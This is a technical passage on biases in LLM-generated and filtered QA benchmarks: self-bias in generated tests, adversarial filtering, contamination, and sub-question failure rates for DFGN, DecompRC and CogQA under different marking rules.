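Both the model-written and the human-written sets had items with missing questions, missing options or wrong answer keys. GPT-4o mini rated the quality of each item out of 10, and the model-written items averaged 8.1 against 7.2 for the human-written ones. The rating combines the correctness of the key with relevance and clarity, so it doesn't measure how often the keys are wrong. The model-written set gave very different results from the human-written set despite its higher rating, and the comparison can't show which results are closer to the truth.

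When the researchers regenerated the questions with a newer model, the gap in responses shrank to 2–3 points, but only when they gave the model topics extracted from the human-written questions. The choice of topics therefore probably caused part of the original gap.

### How much a model gains on its own test

If a model writes the test and then takes it, the skew may favour that model. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, call this self-bias and measure it in two steps:

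- relative score = the model's accuracy ÷ the average accuracy of a group of reference models
- self-bias = relative score on the model's own test − relative score on a human-written test

The first step is needed because tests differ in difficulty. Suppose a model scores 66% on its own test, where the reference models average 60%, and 70% on a human-written test, where the reference models also average 70%. Its relative scores are 1.10 and 1.00, so its self-bias is 0.10, even though its accuracy was lower on its own test.

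Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each wrote tests of mathematics and language understanding. The human-written benchmarks MATH and MMLU-Pro served as the comparison. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. On a test with an average accuracy of 60%, that is about 6 and 3.5 percentage points, enough to change the ranking of models with similar scores.

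### Where the gain comes from

Yuan and colleagues then looked for three causes, changing one part of the test at a time:

| Cause | What they tested | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Human-written questions with the model's own answer keys | 0.092 (67%) | 0.055 (80%) |
| Question domain | The model's questions, reworded and labelled by a stand-in for human annotators | 0.025 (18%) | 0.008 (11%) |
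| Language style | Human-written questions and keys, with the questions reworded by the model | 0.021 (15%) | 0.006 (9%) |

The percentages are shares of the sum of the three effects. That sum is larger than the self-bias itself (0.137 against 0.103 in mathematics), so the causes must overlap.

OpenAI's o3-mini stood in for human annotators only in the question domain experiment, since the other two used human-written questions with human answer keys. If o3-mini makes the same mistakes as some of the models it labels for, the figure for question domain also includes some label bias.

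Wrong labels matter most because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose 12% of the generator's labels are wrong. If the generator gives the same wrong answer on two-thirds of those questions when it is tested, it gains 8 points from its own errors. Another model that makes the same mistakes on a quarter of those questions gains only 3 points, and it loses credit whenever it answers one of these questions correctly.

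Yuan and colleagues also prove that this holds on average. Let pᵢ(y) be the probability that model i gives answer y, and let T be the number of models. The average rate at which models agree with their own keys exceeds the rate at which they agree with the keys of a randomly drawn model by:

(1 / 2T²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ Σ_y (pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y))²

A sum of squares can't be negative, and this one is zero only if all the models answer alike. For example, suppose one model answers A 80% of the time and another 40% of the time, and both otherwise answer B. On average, they agree with their own keys 60% of the time and with each other's 44% of the time. The proof covers only the average, so a model whose answers vary a lot may agree with a more consistent model's keys more often than with its own.

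Checking the answer keys should therefore remove the largest part of self-bias and leave the parts due to domain and style. If a reviewer removed 90% of the wrong keys and the bias they cause fell in proportion, total self-bias would fall from 0.103 to about 0.04 in mathematics and from 0.058 to less than 0.02 in language understanding. A reviewer who tends to accept the displayed answer would reduce the bias less.

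### What reduces self-bias

Yuan and colleagues tried three changes to the questions and keys, and then combined tests from several models:

- Shared topics. Each generator receives the topic lists of all the generators and merges them before writing questions.
- Rewording. A randomly chosen generator rewords each question.
- Label correction. The generator sees how the other models answered its question, with their reasons, and decides on the key again.
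- Merging. The final test draws questions from every generator, either in equal numbers or with more from those whose tests seem less biased.

They repeated the measurement with 16 reference models and added a third task, commonsense reasoning. The starting values therefore differ slightly from those above:

| Self-bias after | Mathematics | Language understanding | Commonsense reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
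| No change | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| Shared topics | 0.118 | 0.075 | 0.106 |
| Rewording | 0.107 | 0.076 | 0.111 |
| Label correction | 0.111 | 0.058 | 0.102 |
| All three | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.093 |
| All three, then equal merging | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| All three, then weighted merging | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Label correction cut self-bias in mathematics by only 8%, but it also fixed few labels. The share of correct labels, as judged by o3-mini, rose from 87.7% to 89.2%, so the number of wrong labels fell by only about an eighth. If wrong labels cause two-thirds of the bias, removing an eighth of them should reduce the total by about 8%, so the result is consistent with the claim that they are the main cause. It is weak evidence of what a thorough human check would achieve, since such a check should remove far more of the wrong labels.

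Merging questions from several models reduced the bias most, mainly by diluting each model's advantage on its own questions. If five models contribute equally, that advantage counts for a fifth as much, because each model wrote only a fifth of the test. All the contributors still have a small advantage over a model that wrote none of the questions.

For the weighted version, a program first merges the tests with equal weights and ranks the models on the result. It then weights each generator's test by how closely its scores match those on the merged test, and repeats this until the weights settle. This requires no human-written test. With three generators, the weights barely reduced self-bias (from 0.031 to 0.030), but with seven they reduced it from 0.008 to 0.005. If most of the generators share a bias, though, the merged test will have it too, and the program will give more weight to the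 biased tests.

The full procedure uses about 30% more tokens, but it brought the results closer to those on human-written tests. In mathematics, the correlation between models' scores on the two kinds of test rose from 0.79 to 0.94.

### Three models that each rank themselves first

A model that writes a test may also score the answers. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied this using translation into English, a task with no single right answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language, in languages including Bemba and Aymara, for which there is little training data. All three models translated every text, and the model that wrote a text scored its translations.

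Each model ranked itself first on average across four languages. Claude, for example, gave itself an average rank of 1.12, while the other two models gave it 1.67. Xu and colleagues define self-bias as the rank a model gives itself minus the rank the other models give it, so a negative value means that the model ranked itself better than the others did.

They also tested the two roles separately. They had an independent program score the translations to isolate the effect of the texts, and they used human-written texts to isolate the effect of the scoring.

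| Model | Bias from the texts alone | Bias from the scoring alone | Both roles together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.12 | −0.30 | −0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.24 | −0.44 | −0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.09 | −0.30 | −0.55 |

For all three models, the bias from both roles together is larger than the bias from the texts alone, and Xu and colleagues conclude from this that the two biases compound. But for Gemini and GPT-4.1, the bias from both roles is smaller than the bias from scoring alone. The scoring experiment used different texts, so its results aren't strictly comparable with the others, and only Claude's results clearly fit the conclusion.

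The measure also exaggerates a model's bias towards itself. It compares the rank the model gives itself with the ranks two competitors give it, and those are lower partly because each competitor favours itself too.

A model can bias an evaluation set by leaving out what it can't do. When Gemini wrote Bemba texts together with their English translations, the translations had an average error score of 2.73, compared with 8.49 when it wrote only the texts. Evidently, it wrote texts that were easier to translate. A model that writes questions and answers together can similarly leave out questions it would get wrong, even if all the answers it writes are correct.

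Repetitive writing is another source of bias. Each model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled other models' texts, even on different topics. For all three models, the texts introduced less bias when Xu and colleagues kept the 50 most varied of each 200 than when they kept the 50 most similar.

Most of this bias should be much weaker for factual questions in English with fixed answers. A program compares each answer with the key, so no model scores its own output. The texts were also much less of a problem in English, where all three models write varied prose. For translations from English into Bemba and Aymara, self-bias never exceeded 0.15 in either direction. The choice of questions remains a risk, as do wrong keys, which play no part in the translation experiment. Some scoring bias can also return if a builder uses a model to decide whether "Salma Hayek" and "Salma Hayek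 Pinault" are the same answer.

The safest choice is a generator that isn't among the models under test. Self-bias matters less when the tested models differ a lot. The three weaker open models ranked in the same order with all three generators.

### DecompRC on its own sub-questions

In the running example, DecompRC's splitter wrote the sub-questions, people corrected them, and Tang and colleagues then tested DecompRC on them, along with two other systems, DFGN and CogQA. The answer keys came from HotpotQA and from article titles, so the largest cause of self-bias in Yuan and colleagues' experiments is absent. DecompRC could still benefit from the style of the sub-questions and from which ones were included.

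Style is the more obvious concern, because Min and colleagues trained DecompRC's reading model on deliberately ungrammatical questions. Any clumsy sub-questions the reviewers left in the set would resemble that training data.

If DecompRC has an advantage on the sub-questions, its lead over the other systems should be larger there than on the whole questions, which people wrote. In exact-match points, its leads were:

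| | Whole question | First sub-question | Second sub-question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead over DFGN | 5.0 | 6.4 | 7.5 |
| Lead over CogQA | 9.9 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

The lead grew against DFGN and shrank against CogQA. With 1,000 items, chance alone could change a lead by up to about six points, which may explain the growth against DFGN. The drop against CogQA is probably real and rules out a large advantage over every competitor, but a smaller one is still possible because CogQA may be better at short questions than at long ones.

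A larger lead would have been weak evidence too, because DecompRC's reading model was trained on single-hop questions, including SQuAD's, and should answer sub-questions well no matter how they were produced.

The test on 50 questions described earlier doesn't rule out a bias in favor of DecompRC. DecompRC scored no higher with copied sub-questions than with freely written ones, so it doesn't seem to benefit from its own wording. But clumsy wording could still give it an advantage by lowering only the other systems' scores, and nobody tested those systems on both versions.

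The whole questions may not be a neutral standard either. On HotpotQA's test set, Min and colleagues list DecompRC at 69.6 F1 and DFGN at 68.5, a lead of about one point. On the whole questions in Tang and colleagues' set, DecompRC leads by almost six points, 77.6 to 72.0. Part of the change comes from leaving out comparison questions, on which DecompRC is weak, and the versions of DFGN may differ. But DecompRC also scored five points higher on this set than on all the "bridge" questions in the development set (72.5). Removing questions with wrong answer keys could explain two or three of those points. Removing single-hop questions should have lowered the score, since DecompRC does better on them. The selected questions may therefore suit DecompRC particularly well, in which case its leads on the whole questions are too large to serve as a baseline.

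A simple, direct test would be to rewrite 200 of the sub-questions from scratch and give both versions to all three systems. Any change in DecompRC's lead between the versions would come from the wording.

### Filters that work against a model

Filters can cause the opposite bias. Many builders make a test harder by removing the questions a model answers correctly, which makes the remaining test especially hard for that model. Suppose models A and B each get 800 of 1,000 questions right but make partly different mistakes. If the builder keeps only the 200 questions that A got wrong, A scores 0%. B might answer 80 of them correctly and score 40%, though the two models were equally accurate on the full set.

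Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested this with 18 language models and four datasets, two about whether one sentence follows from another and two about common sense. Their filter, AFLite, works in rounds:

1. The filter model turns each question into a list of numbers.
2. The program trains many simple classifiers on these numbers, each with a different random part of the training questions.
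3. It removes every test question that more than a set share of the classifiers get right.
4. It repeats the process with the remaining questions until few are left to remove.

Stronger filter models produced tests that were harder for nearly all models. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, no model scored above 45%, where guessing would score about 33%.

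Filtering hurt a model's ranking most when the filter was built on the same base model. Phang and colleagues trained the filter models and the tested models separately, but the two models in each pair started from the same base model. Nearly every model fell several places when the filter shared its base model, and none rose. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of filter. Some of those changes are noise, because models whose scores are all close to what guessing would give can swap places by chance.

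Human annotators had also disagreed most on the remaining questions. These questions may be hard, ambiguous or mislabelled, and the filter can't distinguish these cases. A difficulty filter therefore sends reviewers a larger share of doubtful items than the source contained.

A similar effect can occur when people write questions to fool a particular model. In the later rounds of ANLI, which was built this way, the model that writers had to fool scored well below chance, while most other models scored at chance. Few such datasets exist, so the evidence is weaker than it is for filters.

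Several sets discussed here carry some of this bias. HotpotQA's development set contains only questions that a 2018 model couldn't answer with confidence. *Demystifying Deep Search* describes WebDetective's filter, which drops questions that Qwen3-235B can answer from memory and keeps those it can answer from the full evidence. The first rule puts Qwen3 at a disadvantage, because other models may still remember some of the answers. The second favours Qwen3, since it can solve every remaining question once it has the right sentences. A reasoning version of Qwen3-235B answered 21.5% of the questions in the final set, while the best model, o3-Pro, answered 56%. Without scores on the unfiltered questions, nobody can tell how much of that gap comes from the filter.

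Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not judging a set's difficulty by the filter model's score. They also suggest filtering with several models, which would spread the disadvantage among them but still favour disputed questions. When one model both writes and filters the questions, self-bias and filter bias won't necessarily cancel out, because they have different causes and may differ in size.

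### Questions that drop out along the way

Even without a filter, a pipeline selects for questions that fit its format. In Min and colleagues' sample, 8% of the multi-hop questions fit none of the three types that DecompRC can split. Others can be split, but the text doesn't state the answer to each sub-question in a form that can be copied. One asks which of two pizza chains has locations in more cities. It splits into one sub-question per chain, but the paragraph about the first chain only describes it as large, without giving a number. Another asks which of two magazines had more previous names, so the reader has to count them.

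Tang and colleagues excluded comparison questions from the start. Their reviewers could repair bad splits, so the set may include some difficult cases, but a question with an unstated step takes much more work to repair than one with a missing verb. If reviewers can only accept or reject items, the set will lose nearly all questions with an unstated step.

Dropping questions that don't split cleanly into sub-questions changes which questions the result applies to. Suppose a pipeline keeps 1,000 questions and drops 300. A model answers all 1,300 correctly as whole questions, but misses at least one sub-question in 50% of the kept questions and would do so in 70% of the dropped ones. The published failure rate is 50%, while the rate for all 1,300 would be about 55%. In practice, the dropped questions could instead have a lower failure rate than the kept ones, and nobody can check without sub-questions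 for them.

Builders can check for some of this bias with little extra work, because the dropped questions still have their original answer keys. They can run the same models on the dropped and the kept questions and compare the scores. A large difference means the finished set doesn't represent the source. Recording why each question was rejected also shows which types of question have disappeared.

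### Source questions already seen in training

Questions from an old dataset carry another bias, because some models may have learned the answers in training. Yuan and colleagues encountered this problem when several models did relatively worse on almost all the generated tests than on the human-written ones. They applied ConStat, which predicts a model's score on a benchmark from its scores on comparable tests and treats an unexpectedly high score as a sign of contamination. It flagged two of the seven models on MATH and four on MMLU-Pro, including GPT-4o. This is only partial confirmation, since ConStat relies on much the same pattern it was supposed to explain. A model could also do well on MATH because its training suits that style of problem.

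A model that has seen MATH, the human-written test, gets an inflated relative score on it, which makes the model's self-bias look smaller than it is. Such contamination would not change the average self-bias of 0.103. The same seven models took the tests and served as the reference group, so their relative scores on MATH average exactly 1, regardless of what any of them had memorised.

In a sub-question set, memorisation can raise the failure rate, because a model that has memorised the answer to a whole question may still fail its sub-questions. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 whole questions correctly by reading and misses a sub-question in 120 of them, a failure rate of 20%. A second model is equally good at every step but has also memorised the answers to another 200 questions, and it misses a sub-question in half of those. Its failure rate is 220 out of 800, or 27.5%.

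The bias can also make the failure rate too low. Tang and colleagues published their sub-questions and answers online, so newer models may have seen those as well. A model that had memorised all three answers would have a very low failure rate without combining any facts.

A tester can set aside the items that a model answers correctly without the paragraphs. To compare several models on the same items, the tester has to set aside every item that any of them answers correctly this way. At the rates Fang and colleagues found on HotpotQA (41% for GPT-4o and 39% for DeepSeek-V3), removing both groups would leave between 20% and 59% of the set. The remaining questions would mostly be about obscure subjects, and they would be selected because these particular models failed to answer them without the paragraphs.

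## What the scores on a sub-question set show

Tang and colleagues used their 1,000 items to test DFGN, DecompRC and CogQA, three of the best HotpotQA systems with public code. This CogQA is unrelated to the 2025 dataset of the same name. All three systems are long out of date, but their results show how to read scores on a sub-question set and how far to trust them.

| Exact match / F1 | Whole question | First sub-question | Second sub-question |
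|---|---|---|---|
| DFGN | 58.1 / 72.0 | 54.6 / 68.5 | 49.3 / 60.8 |
| DecompRC | 63.1 / 77.6 | 61.0 / 75.2 | 56.8 / 70.8 |
| CogQA | 53.2 / 67.8 | 58.6 / 69.7 | 54.0 / 68.5 |

DFGN scored 11 F1 points lower on the second sub-question than on the whole question, and DecompRC scored almost 7 points lower. Yet the sub-question should be easier, because it has the same answer and already includes the bridge entity.

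These averages don't tell us whether a system missed the sub-questions of the same questions it got right. For that, Tang and colleagues sorted the items by which of the three answers were right. These are the items whose whole question was right under exact match:

| | DFGN | DecompRC | CogQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sub-questions right | 230 | 313 | 267 |
| Only the first right | 97 | 72 | 58 |
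| Only the second right | 179 | 191 | 178 |
| Neither right | 75 | 55 | 29 |
| Total | 581 | 631 | 532 |

The sub-question failure rate is the sum of the three middle rows divided by the total. It is 49.8% (265/532) for CogQA, 50.4% for DecompRC and 60.4% for DFGN. Each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so DFGN probably did worse than the other two, but CogQA and DecompRC are too close to rank.

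### What the marking rule changes

When Tang and colleagues read the wrong answers, they found many that were right but worded differently from the key. They therefore marked everything again with partial match, which accepts an answer if either condition holds:

- F1 is above 0.8
- F1 is above 0.6, and the answer contains the key or the key contains the answer

The first condition now accepts "1986 to 2013" for "from 1986 to 2013", and the second accepts "Salma Hayek" for "Salma Hayek Pinault". "World's Best Defender" still fails for "World's Best Goalkeeper", as it should, because neither answer contains the other.

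The rule accepts some wrong answers and rejects some correct ones. It accepts "New York City" when the key is "New York", even if the question asks for a state. It also seems to reject one of Tang and colleagues' three examples of partial matches, in which the key is "Mondelez International, Inc." and the answer is "the company Mondelez International", because F1 is 0.67 and neither string contains the other.

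| | DFGN | DecompRC | CogQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole questions right, partial match | 711 | 770 | 669 |
| At least one sub-question missed | 348 | 296 | 260 |
| Failure rate, partial match | 48.9% | 38.4% | 38.9% |
| Failure rate, exact match | 60.4% | 50.4% | 49.8% |

Changing only the marking rule, from exact match to partial match, lowers the failure rate by 11 to 12 points, slightly more than the difference between the worst system and the best. The number of failures hardly changes. DFGN has 351 under exact match and 348 under partial match. The rate falls because more items have all three answers right, 363 instead of 230 for DFGN, so the failures are a smaller share of a larger total.

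### Allowing for faulty items

Partial match can still score an answer incorrectly if the key is wrong or leaves out a second valid answer. A small calculation shows how much these faults could affect the scores.

Let F be the true failure rate. Let e be the probability that an item counts as a failure even though the system answered both sub-questions correctly. The program then observes all the true failures plus a share e of the rest:

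observed rate = F + (1 − F)e

F = (observed rate − e) / (1 − e)

For CogQA's 49.8% under exact match:

| e | True failure rate F |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 47.2% |
| 0.10 | 44.2% |
| 0.14 | 41.6% |
| 0.26 | 32.2% |

Nobody has measured e for this set, but 0.14 is a reasonable guess. Exact match rejected 12% to 15% of the first sub-answers that partial match accepted. Faulty splits are about as common before review. Min and colleagues found them in 14% of questions that people had split by hand. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues checked 120 splits by a language model in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026), a study of consistency discussed below, and judged 17 faulty, also 14%.

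These are different kinds of error, so an unreviewed set could contain both. Two independent 14% risks combine to about 26%, the value in the last row of the table. That is pessimistic for Tang and colleagues' set, because their reviewers should have removed many of the bad splits. Even at 26%, about a third of the correctly answered questions would still be real failures. Noise could explain the whole result only if the program rejected half of all correct performances.

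The calculation rests on three assumptions. The whole questions that count as right really are right, false failures are equally likely on every item, and no true failure passes as a success. The last one is easy to relax. If a share g of the true failures passes, for example because partial match accepts a wrong answer, the formula becomes:

F = (observed rate − e) / (1 − e − g)

With e = 0.14 and g = 0.10, F is 47.1% instead of 41.6%, so the two kinds of error partly cancel. The same equation, with different letters, gave p for WebDetective. It comes from Rogan and Gladen (1978). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for tests in which one language model marks another's answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when the marking is poor, because the denominator is then close to zero.

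A single value of e also won't fit every system. The 2019 systems mostly copied their answers from the text, whereas a chat model words its own. In *HopWeaver* (2025), which introduces a method for generating multi-hop questions, GPT-4o had 51 exact matches on 100 questions. Another 18 answers were right but in a different form, so exact match rejected 26% of the 69 right answers. Suppose two models both have a true failure rate of 20%, with e = 0.12 for one and e = 0.26 for the other. Their observed failure rates would be about 30% and 41%, and the model with freer wording would look much worse at reasoning.

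Most of this noise comes from the first sub-answer, because the system has not already matched its key. The second sub-question has the same key as the whole question, which the system has matched, so items with a wrong key like "Buffalo" have mostly dropped out. If that key has an awkward form, such as a title ending in "(film)", the system has already produced it once. The second sub-question can still cause a false failure if it is badly worded or if the system words the same answer differently the second time.

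### Did the systems need the bridge entity?

The counts for questions that the systems got wrong allow a further check. If a system normally finds the movie before the year, it should name the right movie much more often when it gets the year right than when it gets it wrong. This is how often each system answered the first sub-question correctly:

| | Whole question right | Whole question wrong |
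|---|---|---|
| DFGN, exact match | 56% | 52% |
| DecompRC, exact match | 61% | 59% |
| CogQA, exact match | 61% | 56% |
| DFGN, partial match | 68% | 56% |
| DecompRC, partial match | 73% | 66% |
| CogQA, partial match | 70% | 60% |

Under exact match, the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Partial match is the better measure here because exact match marks many correct answers wrong, but the differences under partial match are still only 7 to 11 points. A system's success on the whole question depended little on whether it could name the bridge entity.

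This is better evidence than the failure rate alone. Random errors in the first answer key lower the scores in both columns and shrink the gap between them only in proportion to the error rate, so a moderate rate couldn't hide a large gap.

*Understanding and Improving Zero-shot Multi-hop Reasoning in Generative Question Answering* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result for two models that write their answers instead of copying them. It used ComplexWebQuestions, a larger dataset whose questions a program can split reliably. RAG, which read passages containing the answers, got 88% of the whole questions right when it had both sub-questions right, and 75% when it had only the second right. For UnifiedQA, which answered from memory, the figures were 85% and 46%, so the first sub-question mattered much more for UnifiedQA than for RAG.

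### Other explanations for a missed sub-question

Tang and colleagues attribute the failures to word matching, as in the *End of Days* item. They noticed that in many failed items, the wording of the second sub-question closely resembled the text around the answer. They don't say how many failures fit this description, and a system can miss a sub-question for other reasons.

A sub-question can have more than one valid answer, so a model that answers "Penélope Cruz" when the key is "Salma Hayek" may still be correct. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A²Search* that 27.6% of MuSiQue's training questions have more than one valid answer. They had five search models try each question 16 times, then used four stronger models to check whether the evidence found in each attempt supported its answer. A tester could do the same with the missed sub-questions. If the text supports the model's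 answer, the miss isn't evidence of a shortcut.

A system trained on long multi-hop questions may fail on short or clumsy ones because the wording is unfamiliar. This probably explains many of the cases where a system answers the whole question correctly but misses the second sub-question, since both have the same answer and the whole question is harder. Among the whole questions each system got right, DFGN missed the second sub-question 30% of the time, DecompRC 20% and CogQA 16%.

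The wording of the sub-questions is unlikely to explain every failure. DecompRC's reading model was trained on single-hop questions and on ungrammatical ones, yet its failure rate was about the same as CogQA's. Jiang and colleagues trained their models on both whole questions and sub-questions, and the answers were still inconsistent. A tester can check whether wording caused a miss by rephrasing the sub-question in two or three natural ways. If the model then answers correctly, the original error came from the wording and not from a missing fact.

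For the same reason, misses on the first sub-question measure shortcuts better. If only those misses count as failures, the failure rates under partial match are 32% for DFGN, 27% for DecompRC and 30% for CogQA.

A model can get a sub-question wrong and still reach the final answer by sound reasoning, because some questions don't need the intermediate answer, or need only part of it. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, the whole question asks who led France from 1979 until 2012. The date is odd, but the answer in the key is Nicolas Sarkozy. The first sub-question asks for the leader of France in 2012, and its key lists both Sarkozy and François Hollande. The model named only Sarkozy, which was marked wrong, but its reasoning was fine because he was the only one of the two needed for the whole question.

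Removing the paragraph about the bridge entity shows whether a model needs that paragraph to reach its answer. If the answer stays the same, the model has another way to reach it, which may be sound, so someone has to read the remaining text and decide whether it justifies the answer. In the "End of Days" item it doesn't, because the song's paragraph gives the year but doesn't identify the film's star.

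People miss sub-questions too. Su, Cardie and Healey (2025), in *Multi-Hop Question Answering*, tested 40 crowdworkers on a handful of questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA and excluded one worker. The rest got 80.2% of the whole questions and 84.1% of the sub-questions right. They often answered "who" when the question asked "when", or confused people with similar names. If a person has an independent 84.1% chance of getting each of two sub-questions right, they will miss at least one 29% of the time. This is only loosely comparable to Tang and colleagues' 39% failure rate, because the questions differ and careful people tend to be careful on both sub-questions. But a 39% failure rate is less alarming if people might fail 29% of the time than if they never fail, so a sub-question set should come with a human score.

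Tang and colleagues' systems always had both gold paragraphs, but a system that has to search may miss a sub-question because it never found the fact. Mo and colleagues show that checking whether the system retrieved the right passage isn't enough, since a retrieved passage can lack the fact the step needs. For 6,404 steps of MuSiQue questions, they had GPT-4.1-mini judge whether the passages collected so far contained the needed information. They hid the expected answer from the model so that it couldn't simply look for that answer in the passages.

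A tester can also read the reasoning of models that write it out. In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025), people marked where the reasoning of six language models went wrong on HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. If the written reasoning names the right film and the model later misses the sub-question about it, the model probably did not use a shortcut. Reasoning that doesn't name the film is weaker evidence that the model did use one, because a model may not write down every step it uses.

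### Every step right and the whole question wrong

When the systems that Tang and colleagues tested got both sub-questions right under exact match, they usually got the whole question right too. DFGN did so 82% of the time, DecompRC 91% and CogQA 88%.

This problem is much bigger on *Omanic*'s four-step questions. When models had answered all four steps of a question correctly, they got the whole question right only about 60% of the time when answering it directly. Each question has four options, so some of those correct answers are guesses. If a model picks at random whenever it can't work out the answer, a score of 60% means it worked out about 47% of the answers. Guessing also affects which questions count as having all four steps correct, because a model that doesn't know a step still has a one-in-four chance of getting it right.

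Writing out the reasoning raised the 60% figure by 21.9 points. The models evidently had most of the facts but couldn't combine them without writing out the steps. GPT-5.4's answers averaged 13 tokens (word fragments) in direct mode, too few to write out a calculation, and 451 with written reasoning. Written reasoning didn't help when a model had missed three of the four steps (−0.7 points), so it doesn't make up for missing facts.

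Omanic also compares putting the correct earlier answer into each step, as Tang and colleagues did, with carrying the model's own answer forward. In direct mode, models got step 4 wrong 28.3% of the time with correct earlier answers and 33.0% with their own, so most errors at step 4 started at that step. Readers therefore can't compare failure rates on sub-question sets without knowing which method each tester used.

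The marking method affects scores here too. With written reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6's multiple-choice score rose from 55.4% to 73.1%, but its exact-match score on open questions fell from 20.7% to 14.8% because the marking program couldn't find the answers within the model's long explanations.

A model can score lower on whole questions than on their steps even if it combines intermediate answers well, because a whole question can require every step to be right. *Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro got 87.5% of the steps right on six-step questions but only 69.5% of the whole questions, and takes such gaps as a sign that models find it hard to combine intermediate answers. But if the steps were independent, a model with 87.5% accuracy on each would get all six right only 45% of the time, so 69.5% is better than one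 would expect. Errors probably cluster on the same questions, and some questions may allow other routes to the answer. Testing how well a model combines answers requires looking only at questions where it got every step right, as Omanic does.

### Do direct and step-by-step answers agree?

Madhwal and colleagues asked nine language models 1,433 questions from six datasets, including 274 from HotpotQA, without any texts. Each model answered in three ways:

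- directly
- in one reply, after seeing the full list of sub-questions
- one sub-question at a time, with its own earlier answers filled in and without seeing the original question

People had checked every split, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether two answers meant the same thing. This removes much of the noise that bad splits and exact-match scoring would add.

On HotpotQA, GPT-5.1's direct answer agreed with its answer from the full list 78.5% of the time, and with its one-at-a-time answer 76.3% of the time. Many of the disagreements concern questions that the model got wrong anyway. The closest equivalent to a sub-question failure is a right direct answer that the step-by-step answer contradicts:

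| Right direct answers contradicted, HotpotQA | Full list | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 10% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33% | 43% |

For the strongest models, these rates are much lower than Tang and colleagues' failure rates. The two sets of rates aren't directly comparable, though, because Madhwal and colleagues compare only final answers, so a model that names the wrong film but still answers 1999 counts as consistent.

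One contradiction is much like the *True Lies* error. The question asks when the cover artist of *The Savage Frontier* was born. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right date, 5 August 1948, when it answered directly. When it went step by step, it named Keith Parkinson as the artist instead of Larry Elmore and gave Parkinson's date of birth. Madhwal and colleagues suggest that shortcuts cause such cases.

Another of their examples fits that explanation less well. Asked for the tallest building in the state where Yosemite is, the model correctly answered the Wilshire Grand Center. Step by step, it correctly identified the state as California but then named the Salesforce Tower as the state's tallest building. Since it got the state right, a skipped step can't fully explain the error. The model may not reliably identify which building is taller. Asking the direct question again in different words would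 give a baseline for how often its answer changes, and only disagreement above that baseline would count against the model's reasoning.

When GPT-5.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro gave one answer to a question directly and another after splitting it into sub-questions, both answers were wrong about two-thirds of the time. Splitting the question helped about as often as it hurt. Madhwal and colleagues therefore treat disagreement as a warning sign and have the model say "I don't know" when its answers conflict. This method doesn't need an answer key, but it can't detect an error when the model gives the same wrong answer each time.

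### What the documentation should contain

Readers can recalculate Tang and colleagues' results because the paper gives the counts for all eight combinations of right and wrong answers under both marking rules. If it had given only the failure rates, nobody could have checked whether the first sub-answer mattered to the final one. Other corrections remain guesswork because the information is missing. A set's documentation should include:

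| Information | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| Counts for every combination of right and wrong answers, by system | Recalculate the failure rate, separately for each sub-question |
| The systems' answers and the marking program | Apply a different marking rule |
| Estimates of e and g, with the number of answers checked | Correct the rate and see how uncertain the correction is |
| Each item before and after review, with the reason for any change | Judge the corrections and measure the generator's error rate |
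| The cause of every fault found | Tell errors in the source from errors in the new set |
| The texts and answer options shown, and how the tester handled earlier answers | Decide which results are comparable |
| Rejected items and human scores | Check for selection, and compare models with people |

Some recent papers already do parts of this. For each of its 106 changes, *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* publishes the old annotation, the new one, and a note with the quotation or arithmetic behind the change, so readers can see where they disagree. *XHotpotQA* records whether a defect came from HotpotQA and, separately, how its own pipeline handled it.

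In *DRBENCHER* (2026), a test for research agents, 35% of the errors reviewers found came from outdated or incorrect database entries, 28% from ambiguous descriptions and 22% from content a language model made up. The paper also gives the share of correct items with and without the database errors, which separates the quality of the generator from that of its source.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is a good model for reporting corrected rates. It used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of peer-review comments made the same criticism, and it prints the raw and corrected rates side by side. The judge recognised 87.1% of the true matches and 96.8% of the non-matches. Correcting for these errors leaves a raw rate of 20% unchanged but lowers a raw rate of 5% to about 2%, because most of the matches counted in the 5% are false, which readers could not tell from the raw rates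 alone.

Estimating e doesn't have to take long. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), a test of public health knowledge, had pairs of experts review 150 questions and settle their disagreements together, then had single reviewers from the same group check another 650. For a sub-question set, the check can start with the failures, since any right answer marked wrong will be among them. CogQA had 265 failures under exact match. At WebDetective's 2.7 minutes each, one person could read them all in about 12 hours. If 60 turned out to be right answers, 205 of the 532 questions would be true failures, a rate of 38.5%. A second person should also read some of the 267 apparent successes, in case a wrong answer was marked right.
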